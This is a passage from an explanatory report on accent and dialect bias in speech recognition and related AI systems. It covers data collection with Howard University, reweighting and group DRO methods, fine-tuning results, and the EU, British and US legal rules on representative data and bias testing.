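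Three-quarters of the 212 users who answered the question said they would give voice samples to improve recognition of different dialects, and another 18% said they might. Fewer might actually do it, since recording speech takes more effort than answering a survey. Some also expected something in return. One Atlanta participant, who felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" after the failures, offered to help but wanted to be paid.

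## Trials of ways to reduce the gap

The most direct remedy for representation bias is to record more people from the underrepresented group. In September 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, announced Project Elevate Black Voices. By June 2025, they had collected 600 hours of African American English from paid participants.

### Recording African American English with Howard University

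Google's existing recordings of Black customers using its products were a poor source of African American English. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, explains that Black users had learned to change how they spoke to voice products, so the recordings rarely contained their natural speech. Google's privacy rules also limited what it could collect. Dialect classifiers found some of the dialect in the data, but not enough.

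The Howard team therefore recruited people in person. According to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence's Bias*, the researchers held eight events across the country to discuss AI and Black culture. They then invited people to answer ten questions aloud every day for three weeks. Many questions were informal so that participants would speak naturally. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that more than 530 people from 32 states took part and were paid up to $599 each, and that a Black-owned company transcribed the recordings.

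Payments to 530 people would total roughly $317,000 at most, or $530 per hour of speech, not counting events, staff and transcription. Each person supplied a little over an hour on average. Together, the recordings are more than 30 times as long as the 18 hours of unscripted English in Mozilla's collection, which came from a similar number of speakers.

Howard University owns the dataset and decides who may use it. Google funded the project and has a licence to use the recordings commercially. Howard had earlier said that the data would be public, but in June 2025 it announced that only Google and historically Black colleges and universities would have access at first. It would consider other applicants later and give priority to those whose work fits the project's values. This restriction makes misuse less likely, but it also meant that Apple and Amazon could not immediately use the recordings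 to improve their speech recognisers.

Neither partner's announcement gives error rates from before and after training on the new data. The project is good evidence that a university can collect natural dialect speech on this scale, but it doesn't yet show how much of the performance gap such speech would close.

Companies have also paid for recordings in languages that speech datasets lack. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes how Meta supported local groups, including one that created datasets for 11 African languages. Meta's support for Common Voice also helped more than 170 language communities join that project. This funding went mainly to new languages, and the recogniser that Meta released still had a gap of about nine percentage points between British and Irish accents of English.

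### Consent and payment

A voice recording can identify the speaker. One of the project's researchers told The Root that African Americans' distrust of technology was justified, and that the team wanted to collect such sensitive data with people who had close ties to the community. Someone who agrees to help improve speech recognition for a dialect has not necessarily agreed to let a company clone their voice or use it for surveillance. Howard wrote fair-use guidelines for the dataset and has some power to enforce them because it owns the data. Flannery, in *AI and HU*, says the team listened to people's concerns before recording and sent participants a newsletter once the dataset was complete.

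Open datasets give contributors less control over their recordings. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) credits Mozilla with showing the value of open contribution, but points out that contribution alone doesn't determine who governs the recordings or how others may reuse them. Even if a speaker withdraws and the owner deletes the files, models already trained on them remain. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, found that community consent and shared governance were still underdeveloped.

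Payment makes it easier for people with little free time to take part, which should reduce the skew towards younger and richer volunteers. It can also pressure people who need the money into accepting a risk to their privacy. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from a particular group can expose that group to more surveillance.

### Counting scarce examples more heavily

Reweighting is much cheaper than new recordings. Under importance weighting, the developer multiplies each example's error by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the training data:

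weight = γ_g / α_g

Suppose speakers of a dialect are 5% of the bank's callers but supply 1% of its 10,000 training recordings. Each of their recordings gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and every other recording gets 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. The 100 dialect recordings then count as 500 and the other 9,900 as 9,500, so the dialect makes up 5% of the weighted data, as it does of the callers. Resampling has much the same effect, but it draws the dialect recordings about five times as often during training instead of weighting them.

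The weighted error is correct on average, but it is unstable because it depends heavily on 100 recordings. If a recogniser gets 30% of the dialect speakers' requests wrong, the standard error of that rate in a random sample of 100 is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. With 500 real recordings, it would be 2.0 points. Weighting leaves it at 4.6 points because it adds no new speech.

The weight also increases the effect of chance errors. If the 100 recordings happen to be 4.6 points harder than is usual for the dialect, the average training error rises by about 0.05 points without weighting and 0.23 points with it, so the group's contribution to the average varies five times as much. If one person with a faulty microphone supplied ten of the recordings, those ten would count as 50, and the model might learn to associate the microphone's noise with the dialect.

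Rolf and colleagues show that the most stable weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of errors within each group. If errors vary equally in both groups, every recording should have the same weight, and the bank should obtain about 400 more dialect recordings instead of reweighting. Their trials suggest that reweighting is most useful when a group has almost no data.

The developer also needs to know which group each recording belongs to. That rules out many existing datasets, including much of Common Voice. Even with good labels, weights lose their effect if the model fits every training example almost perfectly, because an error near zero is still near zero when multiplied by five.

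### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Its aim is to minimise the highest average loss of any group, where the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. After each round, the program updates every group's weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × group's loss)

The constant η sets how quickly the weights change. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A group with a high loss gains weight, so the next round of training concentrates on it.

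Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the four groups combined hair colour with sex. Only 1,387 photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by linking blond hair with women. The results on new photographs were:

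| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Group DRO had no effect at first because the model had fitted nearly all its training photographs, including those of the smallest group. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so the method had no group to concentrate on. Stopping training early prevented this close fit and more than doubled the worst-served group's accuracy, but average accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Strongly penalizing large values of the model's adjustable numbers had a similar effect, with 86.7% accuracy for the worst-served group.

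In speech recognition, group DRO may give a language more weight in training because its recordings are long. This can happen when recognisers use CTC, a common loss that tends to be higher for longer recordings. In the data studied in *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025), it happened with Spanish, which the recognisers already handled well.

For example, suppose one language always has a loss of 2 because of its long recordings, another always has a loss of 1, and both start with a weight of 0.5. If η is 0.1, the first language's weight will be about 148 (e^5) times the second's after 50 rounds, leaving the second with less than 1% of the total.

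Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They calculated each language's loss on batches of roughly equal total duration. They also divided the loss in the weight formula by the language's current weight plus a constant, which slows the growth of weights that are already large. With a constant of 0.1, the weights in the example would settle at 0.7 and 0.3.

They tested the methods on sets of six languages, using two pretrained models. The measure was the character error rate, which is like word error rate (WER) but counts characters. These are three of the results for Meta's MMS model, with the error rate for the worst-served language first and the average over all six second:

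| Worst-served language | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Min | 60.8% / 23.4% | 86.6% / 30.5% | 56.8% / 22.9% |
| Cantonese | 66.9% / 19.5% | 105.4% / 38.8% | 48.1% / 16.4% |
| Japanese | 90.0% / 26.0% | 62.2% / 29.2% | 57.5% / 24.3% |

Across 14 comparisons, group DRO raised the worst-served language's error rate in seven and the average error rate in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst rate in all 14 and the average in 13. It adds little computation, but a recogniser that gets about half of all characters wrong is still of little use.

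In the two tests that produced the Japanese and Southern Min results, every language had one hour of fine-tuning recordings. Unequal amounts of fine-tuning data therefore cannot explain why Japanese began with an error rate of 90% when the average was 26%. Japanese uses thousands of characters, and an hour of speech probably contains few examples of most of them. The models' original training may also have included less speech in Japanese than in other languages.

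### Fine-tuning on dialect speech

A developer with some suitable recordings can fine-tune an existing recogniser instead of training a new one. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* describes Google's attempt to do this before the Howard dataset existed. The researchers trained a dialect classifier on interviews, YouTube videos and Common Voice, then used it to search anonymised voice queries from southern states and large cities. A larger recogniser transcribed the queries the classifier selected, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller one on these transcribed queries.

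The dialect was scarce in Google's existing data. Only 5% of the original training recordings came from southern states, and the classifier labelled just 2% of those as African American English. The WERs on the main test set were:

| Fine-tuning data | African American English | Mainstream US English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| 5.5 million queries from large cities | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 3 million queries from southern states | 6.1% | 5.5% |
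| Both | 6.0% | 5.2% |

Using both sources narrowed the gap from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8 without making recognition worse for mainstream speakers. The improvement was smaller on a second test set, where the word error rate fell from 6.6% to 6.4% for African American English and rose from 4.3% to 4.4% for Mainstream US English. Using the southern queries alone produced the smallest gap on the main test, 0.6 points, but partly because the recogniser got worse for mainstream speakers. Trials should therefore report the error rate for every group as well as the gap.

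The southern queries helped dialect speakers more than the larger set from the cities, so the choice of recordings mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning also worked better with smaller training steps. With steps the same size as in the original training, it lowered the dialect's WER only to 6.2% and raised the mainstream rate to 5.3%. Steps a third as large gave the better results in the table.

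The new recogniser seems to have learned more about the sounds of African American English. On short phrases that occurred in both kinds of speech, the word error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for African American English and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for Mainstream US English. In one case, the original recogniser wrote "cough" for "car" and the new one got it right.

The trial has two weaknesses. The same classifier selected both the training and test recordings, so speakers whose dialect it failed to detect may have gained less. The training transcripts were also machine-generated, and any mistakes in transcribing dialect speech became label bias in the new recogniser.

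Fine-tuning can help much more when a recogniser starts out badly, as it did for songs in Jamaican Patois. Google's *New ways we’re making speech recognition work for everyone* reports that researchers collected samples from more than 2,000 people with speech impairments and adapted standard recognisers, cutting median WERs by more than 80% on average. However, impaired speech can differ from a recogniser's usual training data far more than an accent does.

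The main risk of fine-tuning is that the model adapts too closely to the new recordings. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on interviews in African American English, it improved on similar interviews but failed badly on a documentary. In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi tested an adapter that narrowed the accent gap without worsening results for any accent group, but they tested it on open encoders rather than complete commercial products.

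Developers can also add a language model to a speech recogniser. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) examined words that the dialect's speakers often pronounce differently, such as those ending in "-ing" or a consonant cluster. Adding a language model reduced the number of wrong transcriptions from 12,734 to 8,283 (35%). It would also help mainstream speakers, so the figure doesn't show that the gap narrowed. A language model trained on little dialect text could also replace the speaker's grammar with mainstream grammar.

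### Synthetic speech and images

Developers can generate examples when real ones are scarce. To train a bank's speech recogniser, they could have a speech synthesiser read thousands of sentences such as "my card not working" in several voices. For a skin classifier, an image generator could produce pictures of a disease on darker skin. Both methods are cheaper than recruiting people and raise fewer problems of consent, although the generator may have been trained on data from people who never agreed to this use.

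Synthetic speech is most likely to help with words and grammar, because a developer can write sentences that the training data lack. It could also cover names that a recogniser keeps getting wrong. It is less reliable for accents, because a synthesiser trained on few Jamaican speakers may produce the same inaccurate accent 10,000 times, and a recogniser trained on that speech may get no better with real callers.

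Synthetic images carry a similar risk. If a generator was trained on few images of cancers on dark skin, it may just darken pictures of cancers on light skin and miss real differences, such as how visible redness is. The developer should therefore keep synthetic examples out of the test set and measure the gain on real patients or speakers. A useful trial would also compare synthetic examples with the same number of extra real ones, to show how much accuracy developers lose by using the cheaper method.

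### Telling a model to ignore accent

Some companies use voice models to assess people. In University of Washington tests described in *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, even when the words were identical. An employer could try to reduce this bias by adding an instruction such as "Judge only the content of the answer and ignore the speaker's accent."

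The instruction is easy to add and needs no new data, but it may not be enough. Lin and colleagues explain that speech carries words, accent, identity and emotion in one continuous signal, so trying to remove one often damages the others. A model that can't separate accent from fluency can't fully follow the instruction. In their work on dialect, Hofmann and colleagues also found that training on human feedback made language models less openly prejudiced without removing their hidden prejudice. A model might similarly stop mentioning the accent and still give a lower score.

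An employer can check this by scoring the same recordings with and without the instruction. If mainstream speakers average 5.5 and accented speakers average 4.9 for the same script, and the instruction raises both averages by 0.3, the gap is still 0.6 and the scoring is no fairer. The recordings should also include answers of different quality, because a model that gives everyone 5.5 has no gap but doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. Scoring a transcript instead would remove the sound of the accent more reliably.

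### Changes outside the model

A company can reduce the harm from a gap without changing the model. Publishing results for each group is often the first step, and it can put pressure on developers. After the *Gender Shades* audit, all three companies it covered released versions with lower error rates for darker-skinned women. But reporting works only if someone acts on it. British police chiefs went back to a lower threshold for face searches although they knew it was more biased.

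Letting people choose how to enter information helps some of them avoid the part of a system that doesn't work for them. A bank could let callers enter a card number on the keypad or describe the problem in a typed message. But typing may not suit people who have difficulty reading, seeing or using their hands. The bank also needs to tell callers about these options before they have made several failed attempts.

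Transferring the caller to a person is more flexible. The bank could do it on request, after repeated failures, or when the recogniser reports low confidence. Suppose the recogniser fails on 10% of attempts by mainstream speakers and 30% of attempts by dialect speakers, and the bank transfers callers after two failures in a row. If the attempts are independent, 1% of mainstream speakers and 9% of dialect speakers will be transferred. Most of them will get help, but dialect speakers will face the extra delay nine times as often.

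The transfer rule also doesn't help when the system fails to detect an error. The caller whose "card" became "car" went straight to motor insurance, and the recogniser may have given the wrong word a high confidence score. Lin and colleagues describe another failure of this kind, in which a system treats a pause in the middle of a sentence as the end and cuts the speaker off. Offering callers a human agent at the start avoids these problems, but the bank has to pay for more staff.

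Accent-altering software changes the speech instead of the system that receives it. The American company Sanas, for example, sells software that changes call-centre workers' accents while they talk. Such software generates a new version of the worker's speech in another accent and is meant to keep the person's own voice. A company could also run customers' speech through a similar program before passing it to a speech recogniser.

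The software might make calls easier to follow and spare some workers abuse from callers. But if it misrecognizes a word because of the speaker's accent, it may produce the wrong word in clear, fluent speech, making the error hard to notice. It would also leave dialect grammar unchanged unless it changed the words, and then it would no longer be repeating what the person said.

The main objection to software that alters accents is that it puts the burden on the speaker and treats the accent as the fault, when the fault may lie in a recogniser's training data or a listener's prejudice. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that speech systems that enforce standard language treat cultural identities as deviations to correct. A worker who chooses to use the software is in a different position from one whose employer requires it. If a bank alters its customers' speech and saves only the altered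 version, its next training set will contain fewer accents for the recogniser to learn.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The most suitable remedy depends on why the gap exists, and more data treats only some of the possible causes:

| Cause of the gap | Remedy to try | Likely effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples from a group | New recordings or images, or fine-tuning on them | Smaller gap |
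| Enough examples, but too little weight in training | Reweighting or group DRO | Little change if the proportions stay the same |
| Label bias | Labels that measure the truth equally well for each group | The same bias, learned more precisely |
| Learned association | Hiding the trait, or adding examples that contradict the link | Little change, or a stronger association |
| Poor sound or images | Better equipment or another form of input | Little change |

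A developer can test whether a gap comes from having too few examples by adding a modest number of suitable ones and measuring accuracy for every group again. Alloula and colleagues found that a larger share of the training data helped some groups and not others, so a small trial could save the cost of collecting a large dataset. If accuracy doesn't improve, the developer should check the labels and the quality of the recordings before buying more data.

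Learned associations need the most care because a remedy that works on one can fail on another that looks similar. In the celebrity photographs, group DRO weakened the link between blond hair and women because the hair colour labels were mostly right and the data included 1,387 blond men as counterexamples. With interview ratings, the labels themselves may be biased. If human raters gave accented candidates lower scores for equally good answers, a model that predicted those scores perfectly would have learned the prejudice. Group DRO would not correct it, because the training loss would be zero for every group. The employer would first need new ratings from people who judged the answers without hearing the accent.

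## Legal duties on training data and testing

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to use representative data that does not apply yet. British and American law mostly leaves the choice of training data to developers and instead regulates how organisations treat people.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, tune and test these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

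Systems already on the market when Article 10 of the EU AI Act starts to apply are mostly exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Software that scores job interviews for private employers could therefore go on sale in 2027 and remain exempt for years.

The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and the product rules described in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator, give these results for the kinds of system discussed so far:

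| Use | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identifying a person from camera footage by searching a database of faces | High-risk |
| Scoring job interviews | High-risk |
| Setting a person's credit score | High-risk |
| Classifying emergency calls | High-risk |
| Diagnosing skin disease from photographs | High-risk if medical-device law requires an outside assessment |
| Checking by voice that a caller is who they claim to be | Excluded from the entry on remote identification |
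| Routing calls to a bank | Not listed |

The imaginary bank could therefore keep sending callers with some accents to the wrong department without breaching Article 10. If it used the same recogniser to help decide who gets a loan, Article 10 would probably apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several programs as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A recogniser that transcribes job interviews for a scoring program would probably count as part of a high-risk system, although transcription alone is not on the list of high-risk uses. A system can remain high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

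### What "sufficiently representative" means

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must judge this against the system's intended purpose and the people on whom it will be used. They must also consider where and in what setting it will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A combination of datasets can meet the standard even if no single one does.

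The Act sets no percentage for a group's share of the training data. In the earlier worked example, the best share for a small group was 5%, about 12% or 50%, depending on the developer's aim, and a developer could try to defend any of these as "sufficiently representative". Future technical standards may narrow the choice, but a fixed quota would be hard to justify because some groups in the experiments needed much more of their own data than others.

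Article 10 doesn't mention accent or dialect, but its rule about place and setting should help some speakers. For example, developers would find it hard to defend a Dutch interview system intended for Flanders if they had used only recordings from the Netherlands and had never checked whether it worked for Flemish speakers.

Article 10 can apply to label bias and feedback loops as well as representation bias. Developers must record their assumptions about what the data measure. The hospital algorithm's error came from one such assumption, that the cost of care measures illness. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also applies the quality standard to labels. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's output affects its future data, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them.

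The EU AI Act sets no maximum performance gap between groups, but Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A buyer may therefore learn about a gap before choosing a threshold.

### When developers may use data on ethnicity

To compare error rates by ethnicity, a developer needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data on ethnicity unless an exception applies. Accent labels may fall under the same ban if they reveal a speaker's ethnic origin. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the published name of a person's partner, because the name could reveal the person's sexual orientation, another category the ban covers.

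The AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. It was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only the developers of high-risk systems. The July amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use them. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
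- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary.

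Some of these conditions will be awkward in practice. A regulator might expect a company to try synthetic voices before it labels real callers by ethnicity, and the company would then have to explain what the synthetic voices miss, such as dialect grammar. The ban on access by other parties could make it harder to bring in an independent auditor. The company must also delete the data after one correction, so it may need new data to check the next version of the model.

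The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, so the exception already applies. Developers may use sensitive data to look for bias more than a year before Article 10 requires any of them to do so. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* states explicitly that the exception creates no duty to test systems outside the high-risk class. The bank may check whether its phone line fails callers from one ethnic group more often, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

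In the meantime, an EU directive from 2000 already bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment and in services to the public, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

### Police face recognition in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty in trials of live face recognition, because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court thought understandable, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

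According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, algorithms that the Home Office supplies or pays for must be independently tested for bias. Police forces that buy their own algorithms must make sure the algorithms have no unacceptable bias, and national police guidance requires independent tests of live systems before use.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office said it would make clear that all law enforcement technologies need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A planned watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using a technology. The government also promised a law requiring police to use face recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence. It promised a legal code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses such as shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*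 (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

None of this is law yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), but was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Webster also wanted to know who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

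Who decides matters because police chiefs already had independent test results when they returned to the more biased threshold in 2024. A duty to test would not have stopped them, but a maximum permitted gap or a watchdog with the power to set the threshold might have. The announcement includes neither, and it sets no requirements for training data. Leaving out training data is defensible, since a test measures the errors people will face whatever caused them, but it leaves the police dependent on suppliers to find and fix the cause.

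The laboratory found that the replacement algorithm, which police forces can adopt from 2027, made no errors within one range of thresholds. This result is too narrow to support the Home Office's description of the algorithm as "without bias".

### American discrimination law and state rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 10. People who believe an AI system has treated them unfairly mostly rely on older laws, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Both ban discrimination based on race and national origin.

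Title VII covers two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, a worker argues that the employer treated them differently because of a protected trait. In a disparate-impact claim, the worker argues that a neutral-looking practice, such as an automated interview, screens out one group more than others. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Disparate-impact claims fit most of the gaps described so far, because few companies intend their software to work badly for anyone, and the worker does not have to show what was missing from the training data.

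In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order did not change Title VII, so workers can still sue, but they have to find the evidence themselves. Software suppliers may also be liable. In 2024 a federal court in California let a disparate-impact case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

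Several states and cities have added their own rules. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The city sets no minimum ratio. The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can comply without testing for accent bias.

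California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They state that a tool that analyses an applicant's tone of voice could discriminate by race, national origin or disability. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Like Title VII, these rules apply to a system's effects, even if its training data is representative.

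### How far the law protects accents

Title VII does not list accent as a protected characteristic, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, has long defined national-origin discrimination to include treating someone worse for having the "linguistic characteristics" of a national-origin group. An employer that rejects someone because of a Filipino accent may therefore be discriminating by national origin.

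The protection has a large exception. Manuel Fragante, who had moved to Hawaii from the Philippines, got the highest score of 721 people on a written test for a clerk's job in Honolulu. Interviewers turned him down because they found his accent hard to understand, and the job involved talking to the public. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled for the city. It held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if the accent interferes materially with the work, and that courts should look very closely at claims of interference. California's regulations put the burden of proving the interference on the employer.

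This rule could make automated scoring hard to defend. In the University of Washington's tests, voice models transcribed accented speakers well but still scored them lower. An employer that relied on such a score would have trouble arguing that nobody could understand the applicant, since its own software had transcribed the speech accurately. A poor transcript would not prove the point either, because speech recognition software may fail on speech that customers easily understand.

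African American English fits the definition of national origin less well, because most of its speakers and their parents were born in the United States. They would usually have to claim race discrimination, and an employer might answer that it objected to a way of speaking that not all Black people share. A disparate-impact claim avoids part of this problem, since the worker only has to show that the practice disproportionately screens out Black applicants. A white applicant with an Appalachian accent would probably have no claim for either race or national origin discrimination.

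In a March 2025 complaint, the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that Intuit had denied a promotion to a deaf Indigenous employee after an interview on HireVue's platform. It also alleged that this kind of speech software works worse for deaf and non-white speakers. Both companies denied the allegations.

British law is similar on foreign accents. The Equality Act defines race to include national origins, and in 2024 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that comments about a worker's accent could amount to racial harassment. The Act also covers services to the public, so a Jamaican customer could argue that a bank's automated phone line puts people of Jamaican origin at a disadvantage. The bank would have to show that the phone line was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which would be easier if callers could quickly reach a person.

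### The dispute over collecting sensitive data

Supporters of the EU's exception argue that nobody can find a racial gap without knowing people's race. Researchers found the bias in the hospital algorithm, for example, only because they had records of patients' race. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes the problem as a conflict between discrimination law, which gives developers a reason to look for bias, and data-protection law, which restricts the data they need.

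American lenders have faced a similar conflict for decades. Federal rules bar them from asking applicants about race, with some exceptions such as mortgages, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can hide part of a gap between racial groups.

Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, argues against relying on more data in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026). Disability covers so many conditions and circumstances that some groups may be too small for any dataset to represent, and a model may treat their members as outliers even when the data include them. Duell-Piening argues that if more data cannot correct the bias, it is hard to claim that collecting it is necessary. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also cautions that a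 company with data on ethnicity may still be unable to build a fair system, and that some companies could abuse the exception.

The people with the least to gain may also face the greatest privacy risk. Someone with a rare condition is easy to identify even without a name, and a few linked facts, such as migration background, sexual orientation and disability, can be enough to identify a person. Researchers have also extracted personal data from trained models. Duell-Piening adds that people may have good reasons not to disclose a disability, and that they can come under pressure to disclose it when a service has no alternative.

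One reply is that finding bias takes much less data than training a model. The auditor in the earlier example needed about 1,800 customers per group. Those customers could be paid volunteers who had agreed to the test, like the people in the National Physical Laboratory's trials. Their data need never enter the training set, so the model could not leak it. The hospital's case also weakens the argument about necessity, because the hospital needed data on race to discover its problem but not to fix it.

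The reply works less well for very small groups. If one customer in 1,000 has a particular disability, the bank would have to screen about 1.8 million randomly chosen customers to find 1,800 who have it. Recruiting through disability organisations would be quicker, but it would create a list of the people who are easiest to identify. For such groups, Duell-Piening cites a proposal to adapt systems to each person instead of sorting people into categories. For example, a customer could train a speech recogniser on their own voice without the company needing to know why they speak differently.

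More data corrects bias in some systems but not in others. It closed the gap in the Stanford skin test but would not have fixed the hospital algorithm. The law could therefore treat the use of sensitive data for testing differently from its use for training. The case for small test sets, collected with consent, is strong for any group large enough to measure. Before collecting sensitive data on a large scale for training, a developer should have to show in a small trial that such data narrows the gap. Regulators could demand such a trial under Article 4a's test of strict necessity, though the article does not expressly require one.
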